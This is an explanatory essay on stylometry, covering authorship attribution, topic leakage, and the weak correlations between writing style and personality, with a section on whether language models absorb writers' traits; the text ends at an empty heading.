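# What writing style reveals about an author, and whether language models absorb it

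## What counts as style, and what is being asked

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style. Its practitioners count features of a text that have little to do with its subject, such as how often "of" occurs or how long the sentences are, and compare the counts between writers. Most have wanted to find out who wrote a text. Others use similar counts for author profiling, which means inferring traits of the writer, such as age or personality, without identifying them. Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, learn from the writing of an enormous number of people. A newer question, still unresolved, is whether they learn something about those people from stylistic features, and whether this changes how the models behave.

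Here are three invented sentences: "I came to the house on Sunday. The door was open, and nobody had fed the cat. It sat on the stairs and looked at me as if I had been gone for a year."

Someone who knew no English could report a good deal about this passage if they had a list of function words, the small, frequent grammatical words of a language ("I", "to", "the", "as", "had"). The passage has 35 words, and 23 of them are function words, including three first-person singular pronouns. The sentences are 7, 10 and 18 words long, and the only punctuation is three full stops and one comma. To report the stress, the person would also need to hear the passage read aloud. The first sentence has three beats, on "came", "house" and the first half of "Sunday", with two light syllables between the first two beats and one between the last two.

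Here are the first two sentences above, rewritten about a different subject: "I walked to the court on Friday. The judge was ill, and nobody had told the jury." They have the same function words in the same order, the same lengths, the same comma and nearly the same rhythm. Properties like these, which change little with a text's subject, are called non-semantic features. They are never completely separate from meaning, though. Rewriting the passage as a police report would probably remove "I" and "me".

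### Why the small words

A native speaker of English knows well over 100,000 words, of which fewer than 400 are function words: pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. Chung and Pennebaker (2007) report in *The Psychological Functions of Function Words* that these few hundred words make up more than half of daily speech. Because function words are so common, it is easier to measure how often an author uses them. In Chung and Pennebaker's archive of some 96,000 texts, "the" accounts for about 3.5% of all words, so a 2,000-word essay should contain it around 70 times, enough to estimate a rate, while a revealing noun might appear only once.

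Before the 1960s, scholars who wanted to attribute a text usually drew up checklists of whatever had struck them as typical of an author. Kestemont (2014), in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution*, points out that such striking features are rare, tend to belong to a topic or genre, and are as easy for a forger to notice as for a scholar. Function words have these faults to a lesser degree, if at all. Everyone writing in the same language and period uses the same set, so any two of their texts can be compared. Writers can also often choose between function words without changing the meaning. In an example from Juola (2020), in *Authorship Studies and the Dark Side of Social Media Analytics*, a fork can be "to the left", "on the left" or "at the left" of the plate, and neither age, sex nor region seems to explain who writes which.

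Researchers often add that writers choose function words without much attention. Chung and Pennebaker ask their readers to guess how many articles ("a", "an", "the") were on the previous page, expecting them to have no idea. But the experiments behind this claim mostly concern reading. For example, people asked to count the letter "f" in a sentence tend to miss the ones in "of". Kestemont concedes that writers may be more deliberate than readers, so the idea that authors don't control their use of function words is plausible but not well tested.

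Function words are only loosely tied to topic, but some are tied more closely than others. In Chung and Pennebaker's archive, "I" makes up 5.35% of the words in diaries and other personal writing and 1.04% in published work such as novels and newspapers, a fivefold difference that comes from the kind of text. Many attribution studies delete personal pronouns first, which is one guard against topic leakage, where a method that is supposed to detect style succeeds because it detects subject matter.

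Much of the psychological research relies on Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a word-counting program that Pennebaker and colleagues developed. Judges sorted about 2,000 words and word stems into several dozen categories, some grammatical (articles, prepositions) and some about content (religion, death, negative emotion). LIWC reports the percentage of a text's words in each category. For the passage about the cat, it would report 8.6% for first-person singular pronouns, a rate that psychologists call I-talk. The program ignores context, so it counts "mad" as anger in "I'm mad about my lover". Some of these errors cancel out over thousands of texts, but they may not in a single short one.

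### From word lengths to the *Federalist* papers

The idea of identifying writers by counting is older than the interest in function words. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had suggested comparing authors by average word length. The American physicist T. C. Mendenhall thought an average discarded too much information. In *The Characteristic Curves of Composition* (1887), he plotted how many words in each thousand had one letter, two letters, three letters and so on, and hoped the curve would identify a writer as a spectrum of light identifies a chemical element. The first thousand words of *Oliver Twist* had 38 words of one letter, 170 of two, 235 of three and 175 of four.

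Two consecutive thousand-word stretches of *Vanity Fair* had average word lengths of 4.507 and 4.508 letters but visibly different word-length curves. Mendenhall took this as proof that the curve was a better measure than the average. It also shows that Thackeray's curve varied within a single book, and Mendenhall estimated that a reliable curve would need 100,000 words. John Stuart Mill used longer words on average than the novelists, yet his most common word length was two letters, while theirs was three. Mendenhall attributed this to Mill's liberal use of prepositions. A friend who counted word lengths in *A Christmas Carol* found a surplus of seven-letter words where Scrooge's name kept appearing, so subject matter affected even this mechanical count.

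According to Juola's review of the field, *Authorship Attribution* (2008), later studies found that average word length varies within one author's writing and doesn't distinguish one author from another. Average sentence length and several measures of vocabulary size worked little better.

The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace changed the field with their study of the *Federalist* papers, 77 newspaper essays of 1787–1788 urging New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the essays under a shared pseudonym. Historians agreed that Hamilton wrote 43, Madison 14 and Jay 5, and that three were joint work, but Hamilton and Madison had both claimed the remaining 12. Mosteller and Wallace published a summary of their analysis in 1963 and the full version in a book, *Inference and Disputed Authorship*, in 1964.

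Hamilton's and Madison's prose was hard to tell apart. Mosteller and Wallace (1963) note in *Inference in an Authorship Problem* that the two men's sentences in the undisputed papers averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. The rates of some single words distinguished them better. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand. "War" was useless because its rate depended on whether an essay was about armies or voting. Mosteller and Wallace started with 165 candidate words, mostly function words plus others that seemed free of topic, and settled on 30. They estimated each man's rates from 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison.

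Each word then shifts the odds between the two men. In the simplest version of the model, if a word occurs x times in a paper of w thousand words, and Hamilton and Madison use it at rates h and m per thousand, the logarithm of the odds moves towards Hamilton by

x · log(h/m) − w · (h − m).

Mosteller and Wallace use the word "also" as an example, with rates rounded to 0.25 uses per 1,000 words for Hamilton and 0.5 for Madison. Four uses in a 2,000-word paper are about ten times as probable if Madison wrote it. A reader who began undecided should now think Madison ten times as likely as Hamilton, and one who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should come down to about 100 to 1. One word is weak evidence, but the evidence from 30 words adds up. For their main results, they used a more cautious model that allows a writer's rate to vary from one piece to the next, which shrank the odds considerably.

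With their reference settings, that model correctly attributed all 48 Hamilton texts and all 50 Madison texts of known authorship, and it favored Madison for all 12 disputed papers. The weakest case was No. 55, where the odds for Madison were 80 to 1 after they adjusted them downward for known flaws in the method. They also warned against taking the largest odds at face value, because no formula accounts for the chance that one man heavily revised the other's draft.

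They were surprised that a group of eight very common words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an", "also") contributed more to telling the two authors apart than "upon" did. In a simpler parallel analysis, they chose and weighted words using half of the known papers and tested them on the other half. The separation between the two authors on function words (leaving out pronouns and auxiliary verbs) fell from 3.5 standard deviations in the first half to 2.5 in the second. On the words they had thought most likely to vary with topic, it fell from 1.3 to 0.3. This is good evidence that a person's use of function words carries over to new text. The case was favourable, with two candidates, plenty of text and a single genre, although the similarity of the two styles made it harder than most choices between two candidates.

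### Naming a writer and describing one

Attributing Federalist No. 55 to Madison is an example of identification. Identification is closed when the author must be one of a known set, and open when the author may be someone else. Profiling means inferring an author's traits, and success at identification is little reason to expect success at profiling. A researcher can identify a writer by any stable quirk. Hamilton used "upon" about eighteen times as often as Madison, which reveals nothing about the temperament of either. To profile a writer, a researcher needs a habit that many people with the same trait share, and must find it by comparing hundreds or thousands of writers whose traits are already known.

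Chung and Pennebaker illustrate the hope behind profiling with three people who like ice cream. One would "have to say" that they like it, another calls the experience of eating it "certainly quite satisfactory", and the third just says "Yummy". The first sounds tentative, the second stiff and the third relaxed. The example is invented, and it takes measurement to find out whether such impressions are right about real people.

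Some of what a profile picks up will be a temporary state rather than a trait. A trait is a disposition, a lasting tendency that shows across unrelated situations. Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: extraversion, neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood), agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Seraj, Blackburn and Pennebaker (2021), in *Language left behind on social media ...*, followed the posts of 6,803 Reddit users over the two years around a breakup. They found that the users' language began to change three months before the breakup and changed most in the week it happened. Anyone who had only that week's posts might mistake temporary unhappiness for a lasting trait. Telling the two apart requires writing from several times and settings.

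Researchers report how well profiling works with two kinds of number. One is a correlation, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across people. It runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (they move exactly together), and is negative when one rises as the other falls. Small correlations are weaker than they sound. Suppose a stylistic habit correlates at 0.1 with some trait, and both follow a bell curve. About 53% of the people in the top half for the habit will also be in the top half for the trait, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.3 the figure is about 60%, which may matter to a researcher with ten thousand texts but is close to worthless for judging one person.

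Accuracy, the share of correct guesses, is only meaningful when compared with a baseline, the accuracy someone could get without reading the text. Among the *Federalist* essays, 43 are undisputedly by Hamilton and 14 by Madison. Always guessing "Hamilton" for these 57 essays would be right 75% of the time, so a method with 78% accuracy would improve on the baseline by only three percentage points.

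### Three claims about language models

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the model receives text from a vast corpus and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the values to make the actual next piece slightly more probable, and repeats this across the whole corpus. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller dataset, such as helpful answers to questions or one person's collected essays.

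Tracking style helps a language model predict text. An essay that uses "upon" four times on its first page will probably use it again on the second, so a model that detects the habit will predict the second page better. If anxious people write differently from calm ones, detecting anxiety might help too. But tracking a writer's traits is different from sharing them, and there are three separate claims here that are easy to confuse.

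Suppose Nora, who blogs about gardening, is a worrier and politically conservative but mentions neither. Representation is the claim that a model encodes such traits internally. Recognition is the claim that it can say who wrote an unsigned post. To test for representation, researchers take the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a post, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the writer is anxious. A model could represent Nora's anxiety without recognizing her. For example, the probe might succeed on a post she wrote after the model's training ended, but the model couldn't name her if none of her writing was in its training data.

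Suppose Nora's blog was in the corpus after all, and the model does name Nora. Its answers about a job offer or a tax cut may still be no more worried and no more conservative than they would have been without the blog. That would be recognition without adoption. Adoption means that the model comes to behave as Nora would, on matters unrelated to gardening and without anyone asking it to. The last condition matters because models can play a persona, a character with its own style, opinions and habits, and drop it when the conversation changes. A convincing imitation of Nora on request shows that the model can play her, but its own dispositions may be unchanged.

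The three claims also don't build on one another. For example, fine-tuning on unsigned posts might make a model more anxious while leaving it unable to name their author.

Adoption is also the claim for which style and content are easiest to confuse. If Nora's posts complained about property taxes, a model trained on them could pick up conservative views from the complaints rather than from her commas. A fair test needs text that has the writer's style but none of the writer's opinions. In subliminal learning, an extreme case, a "student" model acquires a trait of a "teacher" model by training on data that the teacher generated and that has no visible relation to the trait. Whether a human writer's function words and punctuation can have a similar effect is a separate question, because a person and a language model have far less in common than two language models do.

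## How to measure style without measuring topic

Measuring style takes five steps. A researcher chooses features, counts them in each text, puts the counts on a common scale, computes how far apart the texts are, and then checks that the texts' subjects aren't producing the result. The first four steps are mostly arithmetic. The last step, guarding against topic leakage, is harder because each author tends to keep writing about the same subjects.

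### From counts to a distance

Suppose a researcher wants to know how alike two 1,000-word texts, A and B, are in their use of "the", "of", "but" and "with". Researchers usually standardize the counts before adding up the differences, because "the" is so common that differences in its count would otherwise outweigh those in the other three. To do this, the researcher takes a reference corpus, such as a few dozen novels, and calculates each word's average rate per 1,000 words and its standard deviation, which measures how much the rate typically varies from one text to another. The researcher then converts each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average.

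Burrows's Delta, which owes its name to the literary scholar John Burrows, is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts. For n words,

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) · Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|,

where zᵢ(A) is the rate of word i in text A, minus the corpus average, divided by the corpus standard deviation. Here is the calculation for the two texts. All the numbers are invented, and rates are per 1,000 words.

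| Word | Corpus average | Standard deviation | Text A | Text B | z-score of A | z-score of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| of | 30 | 5 | 35 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| but | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| with | 8 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The differences add up to 5.0, and dividing by the number of words, four, gives a Delta of 1.25. In the raw counts, "the" accounts for 15 of the total difference of 25. After standardizing, "but" contributes most, although the texts differ by only four uses of it, because its count is usually close to five in the novels of this imaginary corpus.

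A Delta of 1.25 means little on its own. To attribute a disputed text, a researcher computes the Delta between the text and a sample of each candidate's writing, then picks the candidate with the smallest. One candidate will always have the smallest Delta, even if none of them wrote the text. Plecháč, Bobenhausen and Hammerich's *Versification and authorship attribution* introduces two of the common variants: Quadratic Delta, which squares the differences, and Cosine Delta, which measures the angle between the two lists of z-scores.

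Four words are also far too few, and 1,000-word texts are far too short. Real applications use many more words and longer texts. A writer who averages five uses of "but" per thousand words will often use three or seven by chance, and a difference of two is a full standard deviation in the table. Gorman (2022), in *Universal Dependencies and Author Attribution of Short Texts with Syntax Alone*, cites tests by Maciej Eder in which Delta and two other common classifiers became unreliable on texts shorter than a few thousand words.

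### Punctuation without words

Removing the words from the passage about the cat in the previous section leaves a full stop, a comma and two more full stops. With a whole book, sequences like this work surprisingly well for recognizing the author.

Darmon, Bazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Pull out all the stops*, took 14,947 English documents by 651 authors from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older books. Every author had at least ten documents. They kept ten punctuation marks and left out hyphens and dashes, which the library's files don't distinguish reliably. From each document they computed six features:

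- how often each mark occurs
- how often each ordered pair of marks occurs in succession, such as a comma followed by a full stop
- how likely each mark is to follow a given mark
- how often sentences of each length occur
- how often each number of words separates two successive marks
- the average number of words between the two marks of each ordered pair

A neural network trained on 80% of the documents, using all six features, correctly identified who wrote the rest 72% of the time. Guessing at random in proportion to each author's output would be right 0.24% of the time. Accuracy was 62% with pairs of marks alone, 36% with the frequencies of single marks, and 20% with sentence lengths. The order of the marks therefore carries a good deal of information that their frequencies don't.

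It is harder to tell how much of this is the author's own habit. Darmon and colleagues trained the same kind of network to sort documents into 32 genres, and it reached 65% accuracy from pairs of punctuation marks alone, so an author who wrote only one kind of book may be recognizable partly by genre. Punctuation in this corpus also changed over time. Commas and semicolons became rarer, while full stops and quotation marks became more common, so a document's punctuation gives a rough idea of its date, which rules out many of the 651 candidates. Some works may also appear twice under different titles, and the study doesn't separate authors' punctuation from their editors'.

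A stricter test would use authors of the same period who wrote in the same genre for the same publisher. Dillon, Gotelli and Bruzzone (2025) later ran a much smaller test in *Experimental Modeling of Writing Styles for Authorship Verification via Punctuation Analysis*. They applied a tool with nine features, mostly punctuation and word counts, to six short stories by Poe, Dickens and Hemingway. Only three of the 15 possible pairs of stories share an author, so the result is only weak evidence about writers in general.

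### Grammar without words

Gorman used only the grammar of each text, not its vocabulary. A program called a parser labels every word with its part of speech, with properties such as number and tense, and with its relation to the word it depends on. In "fed the cat", for example, "cat" is labeled as a singular noun that is the object of a verb. Gorman combined up to three labels at a time, from a word and the word it depends on, and kept the combinations that apply to at least 5% of words. This left 191 features for English and 1,120 for Polish, which marks far more grammar on its words.

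For each of five languages, Gorman took 20 novels by 20 authors and trained a classifier to identify the author of a small sample. In English, it was right 54% of the time with samples of 50 tokens (roughly, words), 74% with 100 tokens, and 98% with 500. In Polish, the figures were 74%, 88%, and 99%. Chance would be about 5%. The classifier worked even though the parser makes mistakes. In one German example, the parser mislabeled four of twelve tokens.

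One advantage of such features is that people can understand them. The two most dissimilar English novels were James Fenimore Cooper's *The Last of the Mohicans* and Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. They differed most, by almost four standard deviations, in how often a verb takes a phrase like "at his side" in "fought at his side". Cooper used such phrases constantly, while Twain avoided them.

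But the accuracy figures come from a test with one novel per author, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the novels rather than the authors. A novelist can choose a tense or a type of narrator for a single book. Arthur Achleitner's *Im grünen Tann*, for example, stood out from the other German novels partly because so much of it is in the present tense, which may not be true of his other books. Gorman also drew each sample's 100 tokens at random from across the whole novel, so each sample roughly reflects the book's average. Real 100-word passages vary more, since one may be all dialogue and the next all description, and would probably be harder to attribute.

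### Rhythm

There is little evidence that rhythm reveals personal style, though it seems like a natural place to look. Researchers have measured the order of sentence lengths and the pattern of syllables.

Average sentence length ignores the order of sentences. Two writers may both average 15 words per sentence, even if one alternates short and long sentences and the other writes a page of short ones and then a page of long ones. Drożdż, Oświęcimka and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying origin and character of long-range correlations in narrative texts*, found that sentence lengths in most of the famous literary works they studied vary in a self-similar way, with the same kind of alternation at small and large scales. The pattern was most striking in stream-of-consciousness novels, which suggested that it might be a mark of literary style.

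Zeng, Cui and Li (2025), in *Fractal Illusions*, challenged this by measuring texts that nobody had composed. They used the Hurst exponent, a number between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the length of a sentence does not help predict the lengths of sentences much further on. Above 0.5, long sentences tend to cluster over long stretches. The Chinese novel *Fan Hua* scored 0.65. When Zeng and colleagues removed its punctuation and had twenty students put in new marks at random, it scored 0.81. When they also scrambled its Chinese characters before the students began, it scored 0.82. A text of about 6,000 sentences that 150 students had picked from different books scored 0.83. When a computer shuffled the sentence lengths of these texts, the scores fell to about 0.5.

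Zeng and colleagues conclude that such patterns have little value for studying literary style, but their result may have a simpler explanation than they consider. Each text joins the work of many students, and a student who punctuates sparsely produces a run of long sentences, which is enough to raise the exponent. Either way, a high exponent isn't evidence of an author's design.

The most careful test of syllables concerns Latin, where a syllable is long or short according to the time it takes to pronounce. Orators such as Cicero carefully arranged long and short syllables at the ends of their sentences. *Syllabic Quantity Patterns as Rhythmic Features for Latin Authorship Attribution* (Corbara, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021) converts prose into strings of long and short syllables and tests whether adding these to function words, word lengths and sentence lengths helps to identify authors.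 On 90 texts by 25 authors, adding the syllable patterns raised the accuracy of one standard classifier from 71% to 76%. Across three collections and several sets of other features, the same classifier improved significantly in 7 of 18 comparisons. A neural network never improved significantly, and once did significantly worse. When the classifier already had the best set of other features, the syllable patterns raised its accuracy on the 90 texts only from 91.8% to 92.1%.

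English rhythm depends on stress instead. Corbara and colleagues describe a few studies that look up each word in a pronouncing dictionary and replace it with its pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables. Words like "record" need care because their stress depends on whether they are nouns or verbs. The patterns also still depend partly on subject. A novel that keeps repeating a character's name also repeats the name's rhythm, just as "Scrooge" distorted the count of seven-letter words in *A Christmas Carol*.

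### Keeping the topic out

Choosing features carefully is the simplest protection against topic leakage, as when Mosteller and Wallace rejected the word "war". Researchers have four other methods, which differ in what they hold constant.

**Masking** replaces content words with a symbol. Corbara and colleagues use four versions that Efstathios Stamatatos devised, which look like this when applied to a sentence from the cat passage:

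| What remains of each content word | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The # was #, and nobody had # the #. |
| Its length | The #### was ####, and nobody had ### the ###. |
| Its first and last letters | The d##r was o##n, and nobody had f#d the c#t. |
| Its last two letters | The ##or was ##en, and nobody had #ed the #at. |

On the 90 Latin texts, adding the version that keeps only word lengths gave an accuracy of 73%, while adding either version that keeps some letters gave 88%. The last letters of a Latin word show its case, number or tense, so part of the gain probably comes from grammar. But part may also come from topic, if a classifier can guess masked words the way a reader can guess "cat" from "c#t", especially after "fed". Masking every letter of the content words is the safest way to exclude topic, but it also removes some real information about style.

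**Cross-topic testing** trains a method on some subjects and tests it on others. How well this works depends on how different the subjects are. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) examines a widely used collection of fan fiction, stories that amateurs write about existing films, books and games. The task is to decide whether two stories have the same author, and each source work counts as a topic. A random split of the topics could put *X-Men: Evolution* in the training set and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test set, even though both have the same heroes.

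Sawatphol and colleagues therefore chose 70 source works that were as unlike one another as possible. To test how much topic still helped, they built a model that used only content words, with the grammatical words masked. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this model scored 0.87 with randomly chosen topics and 0.85 with the dissimilar ones. The best method, which compares short strings of letters, scored 0.93 on both.

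A model without access to function words thus did nearly as well as the best one, even on topics chosen to be different. The topics probably still had some similarity, and content words can also reflect an author's habits, since one person writes "begin" where another writes "start". So a good score on unfamiliar topics doesn't prove that a method relies on function words or punctuation. Running a content-only model alongside is an easy way to measure how well content words predict on their own, and it is just as useful when the aim is to infer a writer's traits.

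**Matched pairs** keep the subject the same and vary the author. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, used this method to train style embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts. Training adjusts the network so that texts by the same author get similar lists. Training also requires texts by different authors, which the researchers chose from Reddit in three ways: at random, from the same discussion forum, or from the same conversation.

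Each model's score is the probability that it rates a same-author pair as more similar than a different-author pair, where 0.5 is chance. The model trained on random pairs scored 0.79 on random pairs but only 0.58 when the different authors came from the same conversation, so most of its apparent skill came from detecting topic. The model trained on same-conversation pairs scored between 0.69 and 0.71 on all three tests.

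Matching can introduce a new clue about authorship. In the same-conversation data, all the different-author pairs shared a conversation, but only 27% of the same-author pairs did. A model could therefore do well by treating a shared subject as a sign of different authors. Wegmann and colleagues argue that their model didn't do this, because it should then have performed clearly differently on the random pairs. Matching also doesn't remove every difference in content. If one comment mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", they probably have different authors, whatever their style.

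**Paraphrasing** comes closest to holding the meaning itself constant. Wegmann and colleagues used it for a harder test of the same embeddings. In an invented example, the informal sentence "gonna be late, sorry" is compared with "I apologize, but I will be late", which has the same meaning, and "cant find my keys lol", which has the same style. An embedding that tracks style should rate the second as more similar. The language model they started from matched on style 5% of the time, compared with 42% for the best of their trained models and 24% for a similar model trained on random pairs. Even the best model matched on meaning more often than style, although the test is deliberately difficult because the wrong answer shares so many words with the original.

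Paraphrases can also serve as training data. *StyleDistance* trains embeddings on near-exact paraphrases that a large language model has written in different styles, which avoids having to find pairs of real texts that happen to match. *StyleDistance* (2024) reports that the resulting embeddings also generalize to stylistic features missing from the training examples. The method does depend on the language model changing the style and nothing else. (Writers can use paraphrasing for the opposite purpose, to hide their style from anyone trying to identify them.)

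### How non-semantic are these features?

"I" is the feature most obviously tied to the kind of text, and its frequency differs fivefold between personal and published writing. Someone who compared one person's diary with another's news reports could easily mistake this effect for a difference between the two people. The usual remedy is to delete pronouns, but that also removes the feature that interests many psychologists most. Gorman concedes that topic and genre probably affect grammar as well, though less than they affect vocabulary.

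Punctuation may also reflect an editor's habits rather than the author's. Darmon and colleagues quote an 1889 letter in which Mark Twain says he learned that a proof-reader was improving his punctuation and "telegraphed orders to have him shot". Ancient manuscripts had little or no consistent punctuation, so the commas in a modern edition of Cicero are mostly the editor's. Corbara and colleagues therefore deleted all the commas from their Latin texts and turned the other marks into full stops.

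A different problem with unedited writing is that style measures may pick up how people type and what device they use. When Wegmann and colleagues sorted Reddit comments into seven clusters with their best embedding, two comments by the same author landed in the same cluster 46% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The clusters differed in whether comments ended with a punctuation mark, whether people wrote "i" for "I", where they put line breaks, and whether their apostrophes were curly or straight. Apostrophe shape is unrelated to topic, but it probably depends on the writer's phone or keyboard, so, like Hamilton's "upon", it may help identify a writer without showing what the writer is like.

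Measuring how much a feature depends on subject is therefore better than assuming that it doesn't. A researcher can collect texts by several people who have each written about the same subjects, then compare how much the feature varies between people writing about one subject with how much it varies between subjects for one person. If the variation between people is clearly larger, the feature is a useful sign of the writer. The result will depend on the collection. The frequency of "I" might well pass this test among diarists, but it would probably fail if the same people wrote both diaries and news reports.

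## Estimating personality from style

To find out whether a stylistic habit goes with a personality trait, psychologists usually score participants on each trait using a questionnaire that asks how well various statements describe them. Participants also supply some text, perhaps by writing down whatever comes to mind or donating old Facebook posts. The researchers then run a program such as LIWC on the texts and correlate every category with every trait.

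For *Too good to be true?* (2020), about 790 people each wrote some 120 words of free-flowing thoughts and another 120 of deliberately abusive text. The researchers compared nine traits with 89 LIWC categories, or 801 pairs for each kind of text. In the free-flowing texts, only three traits and 11 categories showed any significant relationship. In the abusive texts, more emotional people used slightly more function words, with a correlation of .15.

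If a study tests 801 correlations, about 40 will pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so a single study's list of markers is unreliable unless the researchers use a stricter threshold. Counts from short texts are also noisy, which hides real differences between people and makes correlations smaller.

An influential early study by Pennebaker and King (1999) found that agreeable people use fewer articles and neurotic people use more first-person pronouns, according to *Using Nuances of Emotion to Identify Personality* (2013). Later research supports the second finding much better than the first.

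### The pooled results

*The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) combined 31 samples, totaling 85,724 people, to examine how the Big Five traits relate to 52 LIWC word categories. The strongest correlation between a category and people's ratings of themselves was between .08 and .14 in absolute value, depending on the trait. Together, the categories explained an average of 5.1% of the variance in a trait, equivalent to a single correlation of about .23. These figures are corrected for random error in the questionnaires. Without that correction, the categories explain 3.8%.

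Most of the 52 categories concern content, and so do most of the strongest markers. Disagreeable people use more anger words, for example, and extraverts use more words about social life. Words of more than six letters, the strongest marker of openness, are the only non-semantic feature to come first for any trait. The correlations for function words are in this table, with long words added for comparison. (The original tables give emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so the signs in the last column are reversed.)

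| Category | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | .09 | .02 | −.04 | −.03 | −.05 |
| All pronouns | −.08 | .00 | .03 | .03 | .08 |
| "I", "me", "my" | −.07 | −.03 | .01 | −.01 | .10 |
| "We", "us", "our" | .00 | .04 | .06 | .07 | −.05 |
| "You", "your" | −.01 | −.01 | .05 | .01 | .00 |
| Prepositions | .02 | .05 | −.02 | .02 | −.03 |
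| Auxiliary verbs | −.05 | −.01 | .01 | .02 | .05 |
| Negations | −.04 | −.06 | −.05 | −.06 | .08 |
| Long words | .11 | .02 | −.02 | −.01 | −.05 |

According to the supplementary tables of Koutsoumpis and colleagues, nine function-word categories together explain 1.3% of the variance in self-reported traits, and 37 content categories explain 3.7%. None of the 52 categories covers punctuation, so the meta-analysis provides no evidence about whether punctuation is related to personality.

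Topic may explain part of even that 1.3%. People high in openness wrote fewer words about home and family, which would probably lower their rate of "I" as well. A Greek study described in *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) found that topic significantly affected four of ten frequent function words.

The correlations also vary with the setting. Use of "we" correlated with conscientiousness at .03 in writing and about .15 in speech. Its correlation with agreeableness was .11 in more formal settings, such as student assignments, and .03 in informal ones. Longer texts mostly gave stronger correlations, and the amount of text per person ranged from an average of 43 words in one sample to more than 115,000 in another.

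Koutsoumpis and colleagues also ran LIWC on their own paper, for fun. A third of its words had more than six letters, which suggested high openness. Its frequent use of "a", "an" and "the" also suggested high openness, along with low neuroticism and low extraversion. They summed up the six authors' personality as "it's complicated". Academic papers contain many long words whoever writes them, so a profile based on one text may reflect the genre rather than the author.

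### What a correlation says about two strangers

Suppose someone has to guess which of two strangers is more neurotic, and always picks the one who uses "I" more. If the habit and the trait both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the probability of guessing correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, plot the difference between the strangers in the habit against their difference in the trait. The guess is right when the two differences have the same sign. If the axes are rescaled and tilted so that the cloud of possible points becomes circular, the wrong guesses fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). They therefore take up arccos(r)/π of the circle, and the formula gives what remains.

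With a correlation of .10, like the one between "I" and neuroticism, the guess is right 53% of the time. It is right about 54% of the time with either the strongest single category in the meta-analysis, which has a correlation of .14, or all the function-word categories together, and about 57% with the full set of 52 categories. Even these figures assume that someone knows the best weight for each category and that the questionnaire has no random error.

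### Why observers' ratings track language better

Some studies replace the questionnaire with ratings by other people. Across five samples totaling 1,637 people, LIWC categories explained 38.5% of the variance in observers' ratings, over seven times the share they explained in self-reports.

The main reason is that the observers formed their impressions largely from the language that the program then measured. For example, swearing correlated with agreeableness at −.39 when observers rated the speakers or writers, but at −.10 when people rated themselves. A reader who sees three swear words in a short text may conclude that the writer is unpleasant. When writers fill in the questionnaire, they have years of other behavior in mind, and they may also want to look good or have a mistaken self-image. Self-reports therefore measure how people see and describe themselves, and strangers' ratings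 measure the impression people make, neither of which is the same as how they tend to behave.

Consistent impressions can still be poor guides to self-reported personality. In two samples with both impressions and self-reports, the average correlation between them ranged from .05 for agreeableness to .16 for extraversion. Correlations were higher in the sample that averaged six observers per person (.21 to .41) than in the one with a single observer per person (.03 to .13).

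The 38.5% is also much less certain than the 5.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between swearing and agreeableness runs from −.71 to −.07. The variance explained for agreeableness jumps from 39% to 64% when LIWC's broader categories, which overlap heavily with the narrow ones, are added to the analysis. With so few samples, this jump could easily be overfitting, where a formula fits chance patterns in its data.

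In 20 of the 260 pairs of a trait and a word category, the category correlated reliably with both self-reports and observers' ratings of the trait. Four of these pairs involve function words: "I", pronouns as a whole, negations and articles. All four concern neuroticism, so the evidence for function words is strongest for that trait.

### The narcissist's "I"

Many people believe that narcissists say "I" a lot. Raskin and Shaw (1988) found some evidence for this in *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns*. They had 48 people talk for about five minutes on any topic and then take a narcissism questionnaire. Those with higher scores tended to use more first-person singular pronouns.

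A much larger study by Carey, Brucks and colleagues (2015) included 4,811 people tested by five laboratories, with several narcissism measures and both private and public tasks. The overall correlation between I-talk and narcissism was .02. At that level, guessing that whichever of two strangers says "I" more is the more narcissistic would be right about 51% of the time. *Could this really be the end?* (2015), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, said the result should end "the nonsense about narcissism and pronoun counts" but probably wouldn't.

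The near-zero result concerns grandiose narcissism, the boastful kind that most people have in mind. *Linguistic Markers of Grandiose Narcissism* (Holtzman, Tackman and colleagues, 2019) looked for other linguistic signs of it in 15 samples and found only correlations below .10. *Notes from the Underground* (Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues) reports five further studies that found more I-talk among people with vulnerable narcissism, the insecure and easily hurt kind, and among people who ruminate. This fits the link between I-talk and distress.

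Readers seem to judge people by the pronouns they use. In the meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues, observers rated people who used "I" more as less conscientious, with a correlation of −.21, but the correlation with self-reported conscientiousness was only −.03. A system trained on observers' ratings could learn this prejudice and score well when tested against such ratings.

### Combining many cues

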